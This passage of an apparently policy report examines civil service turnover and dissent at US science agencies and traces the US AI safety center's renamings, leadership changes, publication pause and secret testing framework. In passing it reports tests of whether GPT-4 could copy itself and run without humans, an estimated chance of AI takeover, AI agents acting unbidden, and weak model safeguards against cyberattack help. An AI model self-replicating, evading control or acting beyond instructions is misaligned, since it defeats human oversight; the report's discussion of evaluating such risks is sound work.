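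The duty to an agency's legal mission is harder to apply, because staff have to interpret it themselves. The head of the EPA's noise office closed it partly because he believed no statute required the program. But Congress had passed the Noise Control Act in 1972, and a more stubborn official might have cited it in refusing to close the office.

Golden and Sherk reach different conclusions, but both approve of staff who argue hard before a decision and then carry it out. Golden admires the civil rights lawyers for doing this, and Sherk praises liberal employees who did it for Trump. Sherk also reports that hostile lawyers at the Labor Department improved the administration's rules by finding flaws before its opponents could, though some of the lawyers' objections were only policy complaints in legal language.

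They disagree about how to get more of this behavior. Sherk would make staff easier to fire, which would probably reduce outright refusals. But Golden's interviews at the EPA suggest that people who fear for their jobs also stop giving useful warnings. One employee there blamed his colleagues for not telling Rita Lavelle, the head of the Superfund program, that she was getting into trouble. Reagan's appointee at the highway agency had little input from his staff when he revoked a rule requiring air bags or automatic seat belts, and the Supreme Court overturned his decision.

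## Who leaves and what it costs, from personnel records

Personnel records cover nearly every federal employee and don't depend on anyone's memory or candor. They show when someone left and at what grade, but not why, so researchers infer motives by comparing groups of employees or time periods. Their results suggest that political conflict drives out some senior managers and has much less effect on everyone below them.

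### Senior executives and new presidents

The broadest study, *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016), uses records of 3.5 million civilian employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees and the military departments. It compares departures in a president's first year with those in other years, adjusting for age, length of service, occupation, agency and local unemployment. It also uses experts' ratings to identify "mismatched" agencies, meaning liberal agencies under a Republican president and conservative ones under a Democrat.

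About 7.7 percent of career senior executives left in an ordinary year and 9.3 percent in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 departures in a group of 7,000. Mismatch mattered most early in a presidency. In the third year, executives in mismatched agencies were 1.7 percentage points more likely to leave than others, but the effect faded after that.

These effects add up over time. Bolton and colleagues estimate that 19.8 percent of executives leave over three years when there is no new president and no mismatch, and the president gives their agency's work high priority. With a new president, a mismatch and low priority, the figure is 25.9 percent, so about three-quarters still stay.

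Below the executives, employees in the top three grades of the standard pay scale, which include many experienced scientists, were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year. Some may have stayed because departures above them created chances of promotion. Among senior executives, a five-point fall in local unemployment raised departures by about as much as the arrival of a new president.

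The study's main weakness is rating agencies instead of people, so a conservative at the EPA counts as mismatched under a Republican president. *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*, by Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker, avoids this problem by using a 2014 survey in which career executives described their own politics and duties. It follows 821 of these executives from March 2015 to July 2017, through the change from Obama to Trump.

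Political views made no clear difference to who left before the election, but liberals left faster afterwards. In Trump's first six months, the estimated chance of leaving was 15 percent for liberals and 6 percent for conservatives. The estimates show a similar gap between executives with many responsibilities, such as setting priorities and writing budgets, and those with few (15 percent against 5), though Doherty and colleagues describe this result as only suggestive. They call the powerful posts "choke points" because the people in them can slow or redirect policy.

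These estimates come from a single change of president and a survey that only 26 percent of career executives answered. Of the 821, 75 left between December 2016 and July 2017, so a few more or fewer departures could have changed the percentages noticeably. The records also don't show which executives chose to go and which were pushed out by the new appointees.

Some liberals left between the election and the inauguration, before Trump could change any policy. This doesn't fit well with Cameron and de Figueiredo's model of quitting in protest, in which officials leave over a policy they have been told to carry out. The model also predicts that moderates leave while the strongest opponents stay. The study can't test that prediction because its method assumes that departures rise or fall steadily from the liberal end of the scale to the conservative end.

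### People who stay but work less well

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million employees. The party makeup of political appointees changed with the president, but the share of Democrats in the career civil service stayed nearly constant. This fits the earlier findings, because a few hundred extra departures among senior executives would barely show in a workforce of that size.

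Many employees therefore work for a president of the other party, and Spenkuch and colleagues asked whether these employees do their jobs less well. The researchers studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose and supervise government contractors, because contracts have measurable costs and deadlines. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of her own party with those under a president of the other party, so differences in ability between officers could not explain the result.

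Cost overruns rose by about 1 percent of a contract's original value under a president of the other party. On a $10 million contract, a typical overrun would rise from roughly $1.7 million to $1.8 million. The effect was strongest on large, complex contracts, which were also more likely to run late. The effect appeared both when Obama replaced Bush and when Trump replaced Obama, so it was not specific to one party's presidents.

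The findings on procurement officers are some of the best evidence of neglect, but they don't show that anyone meant to obstruct the president. Officers' workloads hardly changed with the party in power. In a separate survey, federal employees reported less effort and a weaker attachment to their agency's mission when the other party held the White House. Low morale is therefore a more likely explanation than sabotage. The main weakness of this evidence for judging science agencies is that procurement officers do very different work from toxicologists or drug reviewers. A demoralized reviewer may miss a safety problem, which is harder to measure than a cost overrun.

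These overruns are modest, but critics of job protection can cite them as a drawback of keeping staff who disagree with the president. However, Alexander and Holloway's model suggests that firing at will could make such staff put in even less effort.

### What happens when job protection ends

Several states have already made career staff easier to fire. *Partisan Departures from the Administrative States* (Goehring, 2024) studied Mississippi, which temporarily suspended job protection at five agencies between 2014 and 2020, mostly after scandals or serious failures. The paper compared three of those agencies with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other state agencies that had similar dismissal rates before the suspensions.

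| Agency | Rise in share of staff dismissed | Increase over the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Resources | 11 points in six months | 634% |
| Human Services | 7 points in a year | 211% |
| Education | 5 points in a year | 171% |

Mississippi had a Republican government, and Democrats held many influential posts in these agencies. If managers had used their new freedom against political opponents, Democrats should have left faster. Goehring linked employees to voter files and found no sign of this. Losing protection raised the chance of leaving within a year by 9 percentage points for influential Democrats and 22 points for influential Republicans.

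Length of service was a better predictor. Among employees with at least 25 years in state government, the chance of leaving rose by 33 percentage points. Goehring suggests that leaders wanted to remove the people most attached to the old ways of working, which makes sense after a scandal. Long-serving staff know the most about how their agency works, so losing them may have harmed the agencies even without a partisan purge.

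The party comparison covers only about 310 influential employees in Mississippi, which doesn't register voters by party, so party affiliation is inferred from the primaries people voted in. The individual records also don't show whether someone quit or lost the job. Goehring expects political targeting to be more likely in Washington, where relations between Republicans and career staff are worse.

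Florida's experience was milder after it ended job protection in 2001 for more than 16,000 managers, supervisors and staff in confidential posts. In *Bureaucratic Departures After Civil Service Rollbacks*, Goehring (2025) followed monthly records and found no immediate rise in departures and only a limited one later. The exception was the Department of Education, which was central to Governor Jeb Bush's plans. In the month before he took control of it, unprotected employees there were about five times as likely to leave as protected colleagues. Goehring thinks this spike was probably part of the reorganization, though a one-month spike could have several causes.

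The Manhattan Institute's *Radical Civil Service Reform Is Not Radical* (2025), which supports such reforms, counts about 20 states that have tried some version and argues that most observers find the effects good or, at worst, neutral. Florida's experience is compatible with that view. Mississippi's shows how much can depend on why leaders want the power to fire people. Neither of Goehring's studies measured whether public services got better or worse.

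### The losses since January 2025

Federal science agencies have since lost far more people than an ordinary change of president would explain. The largest cause across the government was the deferred resignation program, in effect a buyout. Employees who accepted went on leave with full pay until September 30, 2025, or until the end of the year if they were eligible to retire.

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 large departments and agencies from the start of 2025 to early January 2026. Nearly 378,000 people left them, by these routes:

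| Route | Share of departures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary retirement or resignation | 46% |
| Buyout | 34% |
| Dismissal or end of a temporary appointment | 11% |
| Early retirement during layoffs or reorganization | 3% |
| Dismissal during a probationary or trial period | 2% |
| Layoff | 2% |
| Other, including death and transfer | 4% |

The mix varied widely across science agencies. In the next table, the EPA's headcount comes from GAO and its departure count from Bravender (2026), *Trump admin details enviro agency exodus*. The FDA's headcount comes from the Partnership to End Addiction, and its departure count, which runs only to November 2025, comes from Agri-Pulse's *Federal workforce shrank significantly in 2025 though a few offices saw gains*. The NIH total comes from KFF Health News (2026), and all other figures come from Zhang (2026), *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under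 Trump*.

| Agency | Staff lost | Buyouts | Layoffs | Other departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 24% (16,990 to 12,956) | 2,624 of 4,378 departures | Few, if any | About 1,750 |
| FDA | 19% (20,912 to 16,901) | Not listed separately | 1,269 of 4,139 departures | 1,425 retirements, 567 expired appointments, and about 880 others, probably mostly resignations |
| NIH | Over 20% (about 4,400 people) | Under a fifth of departures | 807 | Most of the rest |
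| NOAA | About 20% | Under a fifth of departures | None | Many ordinary retirements |
| NIST | 17% | About 80 of more than 700 departures | None | More than 600 |

Some of the FDA's retirements and resignations were probably buyouts too. Dismissals are the hardest to count. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE*, OPM moved firings for misconduct or poor performance into a category called "other separations", which also includes deaths. Courts ordered agencies to reinstate many of the probationary employees they had fired, and some agencies then fired them again.

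Few of the scientists who left had been laid off. Of the 807 people the NIH laid off, 340 worked in contracting and program management and only 71 in general health science. Science magazine analyzed departures of employees with doctorates in science and engineering and found that layoffs accounted for more than 6 percent of them at only one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (republished in the Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone*, 2026). The same analysis found that 14 agencies lost a net 4,224 such employees in 2025, according to the Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*.

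Agencies replaced very few of these people because of a hiring freeze. The EPA hired 166 people while 4,378 left. At the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA and NIST, the number of employees who had not yet earned permanent status fell from 8,010 to 4,691, a much steeper drop than in the department as a whole. Some had earned that status by completing the required service, but few new hires replaced them.

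The government-wide decline in staff has since stopped. OPM's *Workforce Changes* (2026) reports a net loss of about 258,000 employees between January 2025 and September 2026, slightly less than the 264,000 that Bravender reported through the end of January 2026.

### Why these are not counts of protest

Some of these people would have left anyway. At the NIH, more than 1,100 employees with science or engineering doctorates left in 2025, compared with 421 the year before. At the EPA, roughly 1,000 people would have left at the long-run federal departure rate of about 6 percent a year.

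The official categories don't show why the others left. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said 92 percent of the departures in 2025 were voluntary, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. That fairly describes the paperwork, but an employee who expects to be laid off in the fall may take months of paid leave instead, whatever she thinks of the president. Someone who was already planning to retire might take the same offer because it was generous.

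One person can also leave for several reasons. An NIH scientist told KFF Health News that he left in October because the agency had become a "hostile work environment" and had refused to let him work remotely. He said he was "not ready at all to retire". His departure was partly a protest and partly about where he could work, but a personnel record lists only one type of separation.

Comparing agencies also doesn't separate protest from other reasons for leaving. NASA's departures in 2025 equaled 29 percent of its average workforce, almost the same as the EPA's 30 percent, although space exploration is much less divisive than pollution rules. Both agencies had offered buyouts and faced large proposed budget cuts, which probably explain more of the similarity than politics does.

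Government shutdowns also drive people out. Lee's *Employee Turnover Effects of the 2018–2019 United States Federal Government Shutdown* describes a 2025 study that compared agencies that lost their funding for 35 days with agencies that kept it. Departures rose by 19 percent in the affected agencies and resignations by 17 percent. The study assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, which is hard to verify. Still, the findings suggest that the long shutdown of fall 2025 may have added to that year's losses.

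### How departures can give leaders control

An appointee benefits from a departure whether or not it was a protest. If a laboratory director who would have refused to sign a misleading report takes a buyout, the appointee no longer has to overrule her. He can promote someone more sympathetic or leave the post empty. Doherty and colleagues point out that a president may gain control without acting, because the prospect of conflict alone makes some executives leave.

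The people who leave may also be the best placed to object. Executives in powerful posts see decisions early and often have to approve them. Long-serving staff remember how the agency handled similar cases, so they can tell when an appointee breaks with normal practice. Specialists with good job offers have less to lose by objecting, but they can also leave more easily. Former employees can still speak out, as the "Save EPA" group did in the 1980s, but they can't refuse to sign a document or put a dissenting review in the file.

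This kind of control also hurts the appointee. With fewer people able to stop him from weakening a pollution rule, he also has fewer who can write the new rule well enough to survive in court. Agencies can buy in some expertise. Government Executive (2026) reported that spending on research contracts rose 108 percent at NIST between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and commitments for such contracts rose 72 percent at the FDA. Contractors may do good work, but an agency can drop one who raises objections more easily than it can dismiss an employee.

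None of these turnover studies measured whether agencies' decisions changed after people left, so it remains an inference that departures affect control. This inference is most plausible for small units. In a hypothetical example, two specialists must sign each result of a safety test. One unit has 3 specialists who can run the test and another has 60. If two leave each unit, the large one loses about 3 percent of its specialists and can still issue results, but the small one cannot.

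The same departure rate is also riskier for the small unit. If each specialist has a 25 percent chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, the small unit has about a 16 percent chance of ending up with fewer than two, while the large unit's chance is practically zero. If one specialist in three would object in writing to a distorted result, the small unit has one such person and a 25 percent chance of losing her. The large unit has 20, and the chance that all of them leave is about one in a trillion. The real risks are probably higher for both units because colleagues often leave together. An AI testing center with a handful of experts in each field is much closer to the small unit.

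## The US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit in Britain. The office has since been renamed twice and now has no permanent director. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Political appointees made almost all the decisions that changed the office. The only reported staff revolt happened under Biden, and the evidence for it is thin.

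### A small office that needs companies' consent

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department new duties, and the department set up the institute inside NIST to help carry them out. The institute was to write guidelines for safe AI and evaluate new models. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the institute, according to VentureBeat. The budget has hardly grown since then, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets.

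No law requires AI companies to let the center test their models, so the center relies on voluntary agreements. It signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Google, Apple and Meta also agreed to help with its guidelines and standards, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. A company that dislikes the center's methods can presumably stop cooperating.

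Congress has also not established the center in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do so and authorize the center's funding. Without such a law, a Commerce secretary can rename the center, change its mission or replace its director without asking Congress.

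Members of both parties had doubts about the institute from the start. In December 2023, lawmakers on the House Science Committee complained to NIST about a lack of transparency and said the agency had not announced a competitive process for awarding the institute's research grants. They worried about a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to technology billionaires and to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and many consider an AI catastrophe one of the greatest dangers facing humanity.

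### The reported revolt over Paul Christiano

The only staff dispute on record also concerned effective altruism. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign because the institute was expected to hire Paul Christiano for a senior post. At OpenAI, Christiano had pioneered a method of training AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers. He then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and keep running without human help, and concluded that it was ineffective at this.

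The report relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. One source said that NIST had rushed the hiring through without anyone knowing until that day. The appointment reportedly came straight from Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce secretary. The department announced Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety the following month. Nobody is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment.

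If the threats were real, they failed. They also don't fit the usual pattern of career staff resisting a political appointee, because Christiano's post was not political. Staff reportedly objected to his beliefs, fearing that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the welfare of future generations, would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity.

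Christiano had publicly estimated a 22 percent chance that AI systems would take over, although he described his figures as guesses. A measurement scientist could reasonably worry that someone who expects a disaster might choose tests that are likely to find signs of one, or might attach NIST's name to risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of such predictions, put more of the blame on Biden's order, which she said had already directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios".

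The argument for hiring Christiano was that he knew how to do the work. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Biden's order required NIST to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". Christiano's background was in AI, not weapons, so this claim is most convincing if it refers to designing tests. The Commerce Department wanted him to design tests for AI abilities that could threaten national security, which few people had tried before. Kaushik also defended the speed of the hiring on the grounds that the order set tight deadlines.

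But he sympathized with the scientists. He said NIST had always done "methodical measurement research" and that testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was new to the agency. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it was going to make NIST's best people leave.

Both sides raised a valid concern about objectivity, and Christiano's personal views can't settle it. Expecting catastrophe and hoping for a job at an AI company may bias evaluators in opposite directions. The best protection against either bias is to publish the tests and results so that outsiders can look for mistakes. The order of June 2026 therefore damaged the center's credibility more than any one hire could have.

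### The cuts of 2025 and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's executive order at the start of his second term but left the institute in place. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. She praised her colleagues' expertise in her farewell post and did not criticize the new administration in the part Meyer quotes. NIST had no permanent director either. Later that month, the US delegation went to an AI summit in Paris without the institute's staff.

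On February 19, Axios' *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its employees, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff who handled semiconductor subsidies. The institute was especially vulnerable because most of its staff were still on probation. Axios described it as "gutted", and Meyer thought the cuts might end it.

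The more dramatic of those forecasts was wrong. The institute survived and kept testing models, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST as a whole lost 17 percent of its staff that year, but the personnel records don't list the institute separately, so it is still unclear how many of its people lost their jobs. There is also no sign that officials chose them for their opinions, since the administration was firing probationary employees across the government.

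On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick said others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He had been friendlier at his confirmation hearing, where he praised NIST's scientists and called the agency an "essential hub of knowledge".

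NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's mission is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This focus partly answers the old complaint about hypothetical dangers. The center must also check foreign models for backdoors, which is a reasonable job for a government laboratory.

The center is also supposed to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a duty that is harder to combine with testing. If it found a serious flaw in an American model, publishing the result could help a foreign regulator who wanted to restrict that model. Its staff would also be embarrassing an industry that they are supposed to defend under the center's mission statement. None of them is known to have objected publicly to this conflict.

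### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing his new-hire paperwork. The Associated Press wrote more bluntly that the director was "hired and then fired within days", and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said that he was reportedly pushed out after four days.

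The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell pointed to Burns's last employer, Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared a "supply chain risk". That explanation is plausible, but no official has confirmed it on the record.

Burns and Christiano had similar backgrounds, and in both cases somebody apparently distrusted their associates. Christiano got the job despite reported objections from staff, while Burns lost his without any reported staff objection. At least in these two cases, the department's top officials decided who would lead the work.

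The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In May the center announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. The agreements let the center evaluate models before and after public release. Fall said "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential. Axios called the deals a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of safety.

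Fall resigned after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when it told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director" and would bring the scientific leadership the center needed. He may have privately agreed to a short stay. His resignation followed the order to stop publishing, but he has not publicly linked the two, so it can't be counted as a protest.

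Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days. The order gives most of the work to security officials. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, are to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

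A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model evaluations while the administration carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director. The center could still test models and share results inside the government.

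The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A report that ranks models by their ability to break into computer networks is useful to a bank's security team, but criminals could also use it to choose a model. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison is less helpful for a model's most dangerous abilities, because publishing crash tests doesn't teach anyone how to cause a crash.

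That argument is a weaker reason for withholding everything. The center could publish a summary without the details, or wait to publish until a company had fixed a weakness. It could also report results that pose little danger, such as how often a simple trick works on a model.

Despite the pause, the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 17. The assessment found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. It also reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. The pause was supposed to keep similar information from attackers.

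One explanation is that secrecy would have achieved little, because anyone could already run GLM-5.2 and discover its weaknesses. Another is that officials are more comfortable with reports that make American companies look good. A single report can't show which is right. If the center keeps reporting on Chinese models but not American ones, the second explanation will look stronger, though the first could also account for the difference, because most leading American models are not free to download.

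The center has also kept publishing guidance on how to run tests and handle accidents. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. The last two are to notify the government and to share information with the public. On November 24 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful. Comments are due by February 22, 2027.

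The center has mostly stopped publishing the results of its own model tests, but it still tells companies and other evaluators how to test models. The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research".

### Objections from Congress

The best-documented objection to the pause came from Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican. On June 26, he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, asking them to let the center continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it (Budd, 2026).

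Ted Budd supported the administration's security aims and wanted the NSA involved. But he argued that published findings help researchers outside the government, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He also called the center's experts a trusted resource for AI companies. OpenAI had asked for a stronger center shortly before the pause.

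Members of Congress asked again in August why the reports had stopped. On October 19, Zoe Lofgren demanded that Lutnick and the energy secretary respond to earlier inquiries, which may not have concerned the AI center (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). As a member of the minority, she could not force them to answer.

The center therefore had supporters in both parties and in the industry it tests. If Carpenter's theory of reputation is right, such varied support should help an agency resist its leaders. But the pause was apparently still in force in November. The successful agencies Carpenter studied had spent years building their reputations, and the center was less than three years old when the order came.

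### The framework nobody can read

The White House said that on August 1 it finished the testing framework required by the June order, but it did not publish the text. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still secret, even as worries about AI incidents grew.

Protect Democracy, the group that is also challenging Schedule Policy/Career, had requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1, it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices of Cairncross and Kratsios. The group wants to know what the framework requires, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on.

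Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. He argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get early access, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. The administration calls the framework voluntary, but Allen doubts this, partly because the government has punished AI companies that defied it. He is an advocate for one side in the lawsuit, but a company that watched Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could reasonably hesitate before saying no.

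The government first released 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". In September, the two sides agreed on a shorter list of documents. On October 30, the government refused to release any of them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

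The White House did have to describe the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small website that follows AI disputes, reports that the 30 records total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government claimed three exemptions for it, for classified material, information that another law keeps secret, and internal advice.

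Some of that secrecy may be justified, because a foreign government could learn from the tests what American officials fear most. It is harder to see why the legal basis for the framework has to be secret, or the standards a company must meet to become a "trusted partner" with early access to a model.

The secrecy also affects how much outsiders can trust the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that under the June order the NSA's director both sets the threshold for the most advanced models and decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a mistake, no qualified outsider could notice it. The article proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances check the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centers already work for the defense and security agencies,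 so they would not be fully independent, but they take no money from AI companies. The government would still make the final decisions, and the extra review would take some time.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House

In the fall of 2026, the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and the change extended well beyond the center. NIST's page about all its AI work, which was created in 2017 and last edited on September 30, 2026, is titled *Super intelligence*, and the National Science Foundation's page is titled *Super Intelligence*. The second renaming is therefore weak evidence of pressure on the center in particular, whereas Lutnick's 2025 statement presented the first as a change of purpose.

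A change in who supervises the center's senior officials could matter much more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026), based on a report by The Information, cites a White House official who said three of them would move there. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. That was around the time the department dropped Burns, and about two months before Cairncross helped stop the public reports.

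On November 8 the Associated Press reported that, according to two former government officials, people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story still called the center "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which overstated its independence, since it had lost control over its own publications in June.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced evidence that this has happened. But the White House has a stake in the results. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. If the center found that one of those companies had released a dangerous model, the finding would also count against the president's approach.

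Supporters of the move can make a good case too. The White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy. Executive Order 14409 spreads the work across several agencies, and a small office inside NIST can't easily give instructions to the Treasury or the NSA. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the testers would want to reach a senior White House official within hours.

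Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the White House could also give the center more prominence and perhaps a bigger budget, which it badly needs. There is a democratic argument for closeness too, since an elected president is entitled to hear directly from the experts who test a technology he has to make decisions about. However, the center could brief him every day without giving the White House control over what it publishes.

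So far the extra attention has not brought a visible increase in funding, and the center now says much less in public. Its staff may have gained influence in meetings that outsiders know nothing about.

### Very little open resistance

Apart from the reported threats of 2024, there is almost no known staff resistance at the center. No group of its employees is known to have published an open letter, as staff at the EPA and the NIH did. Nobody has resigned in public protest or testified against the center's leaders, and no inspector general has published a finding about the center.

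The leaks are difficult to classify. Somebody told the Journal about the order to stop publishing, and some officials complained to the Journal that the June order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. These sources could have been employees of the center, but they could equally have been Commerce Department appointees losing a fight with the White House. Gizmodo described the affair as a fight inside the administration. The later story about reporting lines came partly from a White House official defending the plan.

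The two officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November had already left the government. They asked for anonymity to protect "current staffers" from repercussions. This is the most direct evidence that people at the center may be afraid to speak, but the former officials may have been more worried than the staff were.

The staff's silence could have other causes. Many of them may agree with the pause, because people who test whether models can help with cyberattacks know well what a careless report could give away. They also still have interesting work. The center has agreements with five leading AI companies and has run a joint exercise with the British institute. Staff may also think secret tests are better than none.

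Others may have left quietly. The Associated Press reported that the center had lost people but did not say how many or why. A good evaluator can usually earn far more at an AI company.

The center's staff also face legal obstacles that EPA employees mostly didn't face in 2025. They handle AI companies' confidential information, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization can go to prison. Whistleblower law doesn't protect someone who gives classified information to a reporter. An employee who thinks her superiors have suppressed a finding can still go to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, but the public might not hear about it for years. The office is so small that colleagues could probably guess who had complained.

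The center does not publish anything like the FDA's signed reviews. If an evaluator wrote a memo in June arguing against the pause, the memo is probably still in the Commerce Department's files.

Congress may soon be able to ask for it. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reported that Lofgren is expected to lead the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. The committee could subpoena the center's unpublished evaluations and question the people who wrote them, in private if the material is classified. The evaluators would have to say whether anyone had objected to the pause or changed their results.

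## What the earlier cases predict for AI safety institutes

An EPA inspector has a legal right to enter a factory, and a drug company must give the FDA its trial data before it can sell a new drug. But an AI safety institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The table lists this and other differences between the three older agencies, the US AI center and Britain's AI Security Institute. The rows on pay and allies are rough judgments.

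| | EPA | NOAA | FDA | US AI center | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Many laws give it duties | Many laws give it duties | Food and drug laws | None of its own | None of its own |
| Size | About 13,000 staff | About 10,000 staff | About 17,000 staff | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff |
| Job protection | Good for most career staff, weaker at the top | As at the EPA | As at the EPA | Weak for recent and fixed-term hires | Civil service rules, but most dismissal claims need two years' service |
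| Outside pay | Somewhat higher | Somewhat higher | Much higher for drug specialists | Far higher | Far higher |
| Power | Makes and enforces rules | Mostly reports | Approves or refuses products | Reports | Reports |
| Signed public record | Partial, in rulemaking files | Forecasts and data | Yes, for most new drugs it approves | No signed reviews | Published results, no known record of dissent |
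| Allies | Environmental groups, mostly Democrats | Both parties, farmers, shippers | Patients, drug companies, both parties | Some members of both parties, OpenAI | The prime minister, MPs from three parties |
| Needs companies' consent for access | No | No | No | Yes, before release | Yes, before release |

NOAA is probably the closest match for the US center. Both belong to the same department, and NOAA mostly reports what it finds and leaves others to act. But anyone can check a hurricane forecast against the weather a few days later, while outsiders may never learn whether an institute was right to report that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

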